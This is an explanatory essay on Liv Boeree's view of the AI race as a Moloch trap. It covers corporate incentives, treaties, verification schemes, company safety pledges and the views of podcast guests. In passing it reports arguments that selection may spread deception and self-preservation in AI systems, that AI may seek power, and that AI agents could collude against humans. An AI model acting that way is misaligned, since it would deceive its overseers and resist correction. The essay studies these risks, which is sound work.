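In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved to slow AI development, which complicated the fourth step, that each company speeds up. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement while other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Eight days later, industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. But companies in a Moloch trap would likely call for a joint slowdown, just as every fish farmer would welcome a rule that bound the whole lake. A company that slowed down alone for a long time and kept its investors and engineers would be much stronger evidence against Boeree.

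### Harm before AGI

Boeree's second argument about AI does not depend on a race to AGI. She developed it with Daniel Schmachtenberger in a March 2023 conversation, which Civilization Emerging describes as explaining how AI will "turn up the pressure" on the economic system. In this view, AI speeds up whatever markets already reward, so better AI will help an industry that profits by harming people to harm them faster. Most inventions improve one kind of activity, but AI can improve almost every kind, and anyone with an incentive to use it will do so.

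She gave Hear This Idea the example of alcohol companies that use AI to improve their marketing and, at the extreme, methamphetamine dealers who use it to sell as much of the drug as possible. Neither example requires AGI. In both, the AI does what its owner asks and the owner's goal is the problem, so the argument holds even if engineers find it easy to make AI follow instructions. Her condition about easy alignment covers these cases only because she spoke of aligning AI with "the best of humanity", which is much more demanding than aligning it with a paying customer.

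AI can also speed up industries that profit from doing good, and Boeree mentioned its use in finding cleaner energy. She called the result "a race of exponentials" and did not claim to know which side would win. To predict net harm, she would have to compare how much AI helps each industry and consider how quickly regulators can respond.

Schmachtenberger made a broader comparison, between global capitalism and the imagined AI that fills the universe with paper clips. According to *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, a summary of the conversation, he described capitalism as a misaligned superintelligence that already exists and uses the intelligence of everyone who works in it to turn labour, ideas and natural resources into capital. In this comparison, capital takes the place of the paper clips.

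Boeree applied a similar idea to single companies on Hear This Idea. She had heard someone say that a corporation's incentives are designed to make it behave like a psychopath. Its main goal is to maximise shareholders' profit, and it has a conscience only if the people in it do. It ignores anything the market does not price, such as a healthy environment. Her host, Fin Moorhouse, added that companies pursue influence and a good reputation because both help them make money. Many researchers similarly expect an AI system with almost any goal to seek power, because power would help it achieve that goal.

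Moorhouse then asked why, if the comparison holds, no company has taken over the world. Boeree credited regulation and legal liability, and suspected that some of the damage, such as that from burning fossil fuels, had only been postponed. The episode's notes quote a different answer from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who thinks corporations are "extremely stupid". A million employees are much less than a million times as clever as one. Natural selection among companies is also weak, because a successful company cannot reliably copy itself. The best-run company never takes over most of the economy in the way that a fitter variant of the COVID virus replaces its rivals across the world.

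The notes support the first point with a study of more than 23,000 publicly traded companies by the physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. If profit rises with the number of employees N as N^β, then β is less than 1.

Boeree accepted much of this but thought the limits came from people, who take about 20 years to become economically productive and care about status. She saw no reason why groups of AI agents would share these weaknesses, and she expected their output to rise faster than their numbers, which would put β above 1. She offered no data for that guess and said she was no expert on how companies are organised. Agents that work together have to divide up tasks and check each other's results, so large groups may still lose some efficiency.

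She is more convincing when she uses Gwern's point that a developer can copy an AI system exactly, as many times as its computers allow, and discard the versions that perform worst. Selection among AI systems could therefore be much stronger than selection among companies. Gwern's objection shows that companies are a poor guide to how powerful a misaligned AI might become, so the fact that no company has taken over the world is little reassurance.

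## How does she think the race can be changed, and what do guests and critics answer?

Boeree sees two ways out of a Moloch trap. Someone can redesign the game so that it stops rewarding the harmful choice, or the players can see where the game is heading and accept a small loss for everyone's good. She described both on Clearer Thinking in November 2023, while discussing how to rid the media of clickbait, and said they seemed "equally impossible, frankly". In practice she argues for a mix of the two. She also wants technology that lets rivals check on each other, and AI companies that compete on safety.

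### Rules, norms and proofs

On Hear This Idea, Boeree called regulation the best mechanism so far for limiting the damage done by industries whose profits conflict with the public good. Casinos have to make some effort to spot addicted customers, and polluters pay penalties. She concluded that AI agents need some regulation too. Her host, Fin Moorhouse, also brought up legal liability. He said a restaurant that poisons a customer can expect a lawsuit, but it was unclear whom to sue when one company leases an AI model to another and the model causes harm.

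A rule works only if breaking it is a bad bet. A fine of just over $299 a month would clean up Alexander's lake only if inspectors caught every polluter. If they catch a farmer with probability p and fine him F, he has a reason to comply when

pF > 299.

To deter, a $1,000 fine therefore needs about a 30 per cent chance of detection, and a $10,000 fine only 3 per cent. This logic may not hold for the most powerful AI, because a company that expects a prize worth trillions might accept any fine a court could impose. A regulator would then have to stop the dangerous project before it finished.

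Boeree puts more faith in norms than many advocates of regulation do. She thinks people naturally punish selfishness, so she regards changing their attitudes as one of the most promising remedies. One of her examples is animal welfare, where people began to condemn cruelty before laws banned it. Another is slavery, which she said people gave up at an economic cost to themselves. Greenberg pointed out that American slaveholders were forced to give it up. Britain also abolished slavery by law, in 1833, and paid the owners £20 million. In both countries, a moral movement persuaded enough people to change the law, and the law then bound the rest.

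She is also excited by "trustless" verification, which lets people check a claim without trusting whoever makes it. She took the idea from cryptocurrency and says she is no expert. One form is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use such proofs in nuclear disarmament.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a scheme of this kind in 2014. It lets inspectors confirm that a warhead due for dismantling is real without learning its secret design. The inspectors fire neutrons through it and through another warhead they know to be genuine, and detectors behind each count how many get through at every point. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads the detectors with counts that a real warhead would bring to 1,000 at every point. Where 300 neutrons should get through,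 for example, the owner loads 700. The inspectors see only the uniform total. An owner could rig one set of detectors to suit a fake, but the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which warhead. A cheating owner therefore has at best an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 per cent chance over five rounds.

An AI version might let a company prove that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit without exposing the model. Armstrong and colleagues found a danger in teams knowing who is ahead, and this kind of proof could also avoid that, because rivals would learn only that a company was obeying the rule, not how far along it was. But a proof about a declared training run cannot rule out a secret one, so governments would still need to know where the large collections of chips are and what they are being used for.

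Greenberg's other example was Kickstarter, which takes backers' money only if their pledges reach a target. A pact on the lake could work the same way and bind nobody until all thousand farmers had signed. Each farmer would then choose between $700 a month with the pact and nothing without it, so even the man who wrecked the original pact by staying out would want to sign. But any one farmer could block the agreement. A handful of AI companies would find unanimity easier, but they would still need someone to enforce the pact, and a new company could start up after they signed.

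### Three treaties

Much of Boeree's hope comes from three international agreements that she sees as escapes from Moloch traps. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs were cheap and worked well, so she thinks the problem should have been too hard to solve, but companies found substitutes and the ban held.

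The treaty also changed countries' incentives. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members later helped poorer ones pay for the switch to alternatives. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Cheating leaves traces in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

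AI has one of these advantages, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and a trade ban could therefore hurt. The substitute is much less clear. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, but a company that gives up superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be giving up everything it was competing for.

Boeree's second precedent is the fall in the number of nuclear weapons from more than 60,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000 or 13,000. On The Last Invention, she credited diplomacy and a system of checks in which each side showed the other how it was disarming, a little at a time. A country that scraps 100 warheads and waits for its rival to do the same needs less trust than one that scraps 10,000 at once, because it has given up only 100 if the rival cheats.

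She dates the success to the years after the Berlin Wall fell, which makes it less encouraging for AI. The two sides had largely stopped being enemies by then, and both had far more warheads than they needed to deter an attack. Whoever leads in AI would have to give up an advantage, which is harder than giving up surplus warheads, especially if they believe that AI could settle the contest for good.

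The treaties show that rivals can leave an arms race but can also re-enter it, and the treaty system has decayed. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Boeree had noted in 2023 that cooperation was starting to fray.

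Argentina, which she praises only in passing for choosing not to develop nuclear weapons, may be a closer parallel. In 1991, Argentina and its rival Brazil set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. They stopped before either had a bomb, as countries would have to stop before any of them had superintelligence. It helped that both had recently moved from military to civilian rule and had little reason to fight.

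Her third precedent is the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, lets the signatories inspect one another's stations, and sets aside their territorial disputes. Boeree points out that Antarctica probably has plenty of resources, but it is extremely cold and nobody was making a fortune there. Unlike the signatories, who gave up hypothetical gains, AI companies would be giving up an existing business.

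Boeree nevertheless wants the United States and China to try every diplomatic option before they accept a race. In November 2025, she told The Last Invention that neither seemed to be trying, at least in public, and that hawkish talk about China was making matters worse. She hopes both will come to see Moloch as their common enemy, like an approaching asteroid. Unlike an asteroid, though, AI is something each government hopes to reach first and own, which is the main obstacle to cooperation.

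### Can companies compete on safety?

In her 2023 talk, Boeree also appealed to the companies for leaders who would refuse to play Moloch's game, and suggested that their companies could compete over safety instead, in a race to the top. When she asked the Effective Altruism Forum for feedback in *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, her wording implied that companies should compete on safety. The alignment researcher who warned that such leaders might be fired suggested emphasizing instead that other people should try to make it possible for companies to do so. That shifts much of the work from chief executives to those who determine how hard restraint is for them, such as regulators, investors, customers and employees.

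AI leaders had made promises before. The physicist Max Tegmark brought AI developers and their critics together in Puerto Rico in 2015, and a set of principles followed at Asilomar, California, two years later. One principle committed AI teams to cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among those who signed. Tegmark told The Last Invention that competition had since compromised almost all of the principles.

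Boeree gave her talk soon after two newer pledges were made. In one, from July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team lasted ten months. Both its leaders left in May 2024, and one, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

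In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outran the company's safety measures, whatever its rivals did. A summary under Boeree's forum post listed the policy among the steps that "point the way". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace.

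This is almost exactly the reasoning that Boeree attributes to a company in a Moloch trap. The reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic also had much to gain by believing it. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned commitments.

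Both cases support the researcher's view that what a company would lose by holding back matters more than its willingness to do so. The losses can become too great long before a board steps in: OpenAI's alignment leaders resigned and Anthropic's leaders changed their policy, without anyone having to fire a chief executive for keeping a promise.

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, a month after Boeree's talk. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of moving too fast. Even so, a board that tried to slow a company down could lose employees to a rival.

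### Guests on Win-Win

Boeree often invites guests onto her podcast who disagree with part of her view or with each other. Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, appeared on the show in February 2024. Win-Win's *Are AI worries overblown?* (2024) introduces him as an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, which is relevant when his organisation criticises one of xAI's competitors. He and Boeree discussed arms races and the danger that regulation will concentrate power or fall under the influence of the companies it is meant to control.

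Boeree had already recommended Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which extends the logic of the race from companies to AI systems. Companies that hand more decisions to AI may outcompete those that don't, and companies will copy whichever systems do best. If deception or self-preservation helps a system survive this process, those traits will spread, even if nobody wants them. Hendrycks proposes to counter this by shaping what AI systems want, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

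Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who appeared together in May 2025, oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. Companies could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of these. These tools are AI's closest equivalent to the replacements for CFCs, but they would have to satisfy companies and armies that may be willing to pay extra for autonomy.

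Bourgon acknowledged to Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that a superintelligence could bring great abundance if people could steer and control it. His institute holds that nobody knows how to do that, so whoever builds one first will lose along with everyone else. Boeree shares much of this fear but is more attracted to the possible benefits. She told The Last Invention that people need to enhance their intelligence to escape problems such as climate change, and that there is a narrow path to a future in which both humans and new kinds of minds flourish.

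Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during Altman's absence, thinks most alignment researchers are trying to solve the wrong problem, because they want to control AI and he expects control to fail. His alternative, "organic alignment", is to raise AI systems that care about people as members of the same group, much as cells cooperate in a body. His company, Softmax, studies how small agents learn to work together in virtual worlds. According to a16z, which also interviewed him, he thinks the only sustainable approach is to build AI that can refuse harmful requests.

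One difficulty that came up in the September 2025 discussion with Boeree is that agents aligned with one another may not be aligned with humans. AI systems could be loyal to each other at humans' expense, as members of a price-fixing cartel are at their customers' expense. Shear's idea also doesn't change the incentives of the race. Unless caring systems also turned out to be better products, a company that took years to raise a caring AI would face the same pressure from faster rivals as one that took years to test an obedient AI.

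Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that AI will change society as fast as Boeree fears. He debated her and her co-host Igor Kurganov in January 2026. In Boeree's summary, he thinks rigid human institutions are the main limit on the pace of change, and that people pay too little attention to what markets imply about AI risk. In Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he said he expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. That would be a large gain but hardly a transformation of society. If American growth rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the economy would be about 16 per cent larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been.

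The argument from markets deserves a closer look, because it resembles Boeree's own advice to bet on disagreements. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so lenders have to offer them higher interest. A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + θg + h,

where ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to someone getting richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no risk give an interest rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent would raise the rate to 11, and a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction would add another 2 points. Cowen told the Dwarkesh Podcast that interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal".

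However, markets are poor at pricing the end of the world, because nobody can collect on a bet that it will happen. A trader who expects it can only borrow and spend early, and few investors would risk their careers on that. Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee a slow race, because an AI company can start using its own model as soon as it is ready, even if hospitals and courts take decades to reorganise around AI.

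In *Anti-Debate*, Boeree (April 2026) asked whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to markets and chief executives. The guests were Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became a public critic. Stephanie Lepp designed the format. After an ordinary debate, each guest had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own, and help look for a synthesis. The search for a synthesis lasted about 26 minutes, more than twice as long as the free debate. Boeree asked forum readers whom they found more persuasive and didn't give a verdict herself.

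Ball opposes most early regulation, but in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* he supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because they would help in almost any future. He thinks rules based on the amount of computing power used in training will work less well over time. He would instead base supervision on how much companies spend on research and development, which they track carefully and tend to overstate because it is tax-deductible. His rule would use an incentive that already exists, as Boeree's argument recommends.

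Kokotajlo worries about who will be in charge. He told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of a few top models, about ten minds could end up deciding almost everything. He has since set out a plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed with Lawfare. He and Ball published joint proposals for transparency in 2024, but they disagree, mainly about whether governments can safely wait until the danger is clearer.

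### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the movement's best-known supporters, published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* the same month as Boeree's talk. In it he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents. A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had argued that big companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors, and that the greatest risk was that China would win while the West held back.

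His argument about lives rests on expected value. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Even on the very generous assumption that getting powerful AI a year earlier would save all of them, a year's delay would save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether a delay would make AI any safer. It might if researchers used the time well, but it might make AI more dangerous if only the most careful companies slowed down.

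Boeree has some sympathy with the complaint about regulation. When she interviewed the British politician Katie Lam in November 2025, she asked whether bureaucracy had turned Britain into a stagnant "nanny state" and criticised an excessive fear of risk. On China, Andreessen argues for moving faster because rivals won't stop. Boeree calls that same reasoning Moloch and sees it as the problem to solve.

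Asked on The Last Invention whether she felt any kinship with the accelerationists, Boeree said she wanted the same marvellous future but called herself a "wisdom accelerator". She thinks technology now shapes social institutions, which then shape people's ideas. Instead, she wants people to decide first what sort of future to leave to their grandchildren, then build institutions on those principles to guide technology.

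Her answer depends on wisdom developing faster than it usually does. She admires the Society Library, a project that maps every argument in a public controversy. She told Hear This Idea that eight analysts had needed about eight months to do this for a single nuclear power station. She suggested that AI might make such work much faster. But wisdom would then depend partly on the technology it was supposed to guide.

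### Between tyranny and chaos

Boeree shows more concern about power in her recent interviews than she did in her 2023 talk. The description of For Humanity's *AI Risk, Superintelligence & The Fight Ahead*, from November 2025, lists surveillance among the subjects she thinks people underrate, along with the role of women and "mama bear energy" in the AI safety movement. Two months later, she talked to the philosopher William MacAskill about the danger that AI could lock an authoritarian government in place.

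She stated the dilemma most clearly in March 2026, when she introduced an episode with the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff. AI makes large-scale censorship and surveillance possible. It can also give violent people access to dangerous information. Fear of the chaos they could cause increases the pressure on governments to restrict what everyone may say and read, which can help produce tyranny.

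This complicates her case for regulation, because a government strong enough to stop an AI race could also misuse the technology. The anti-debate guests discussed a current example, Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and penalised the company by labelling it a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.
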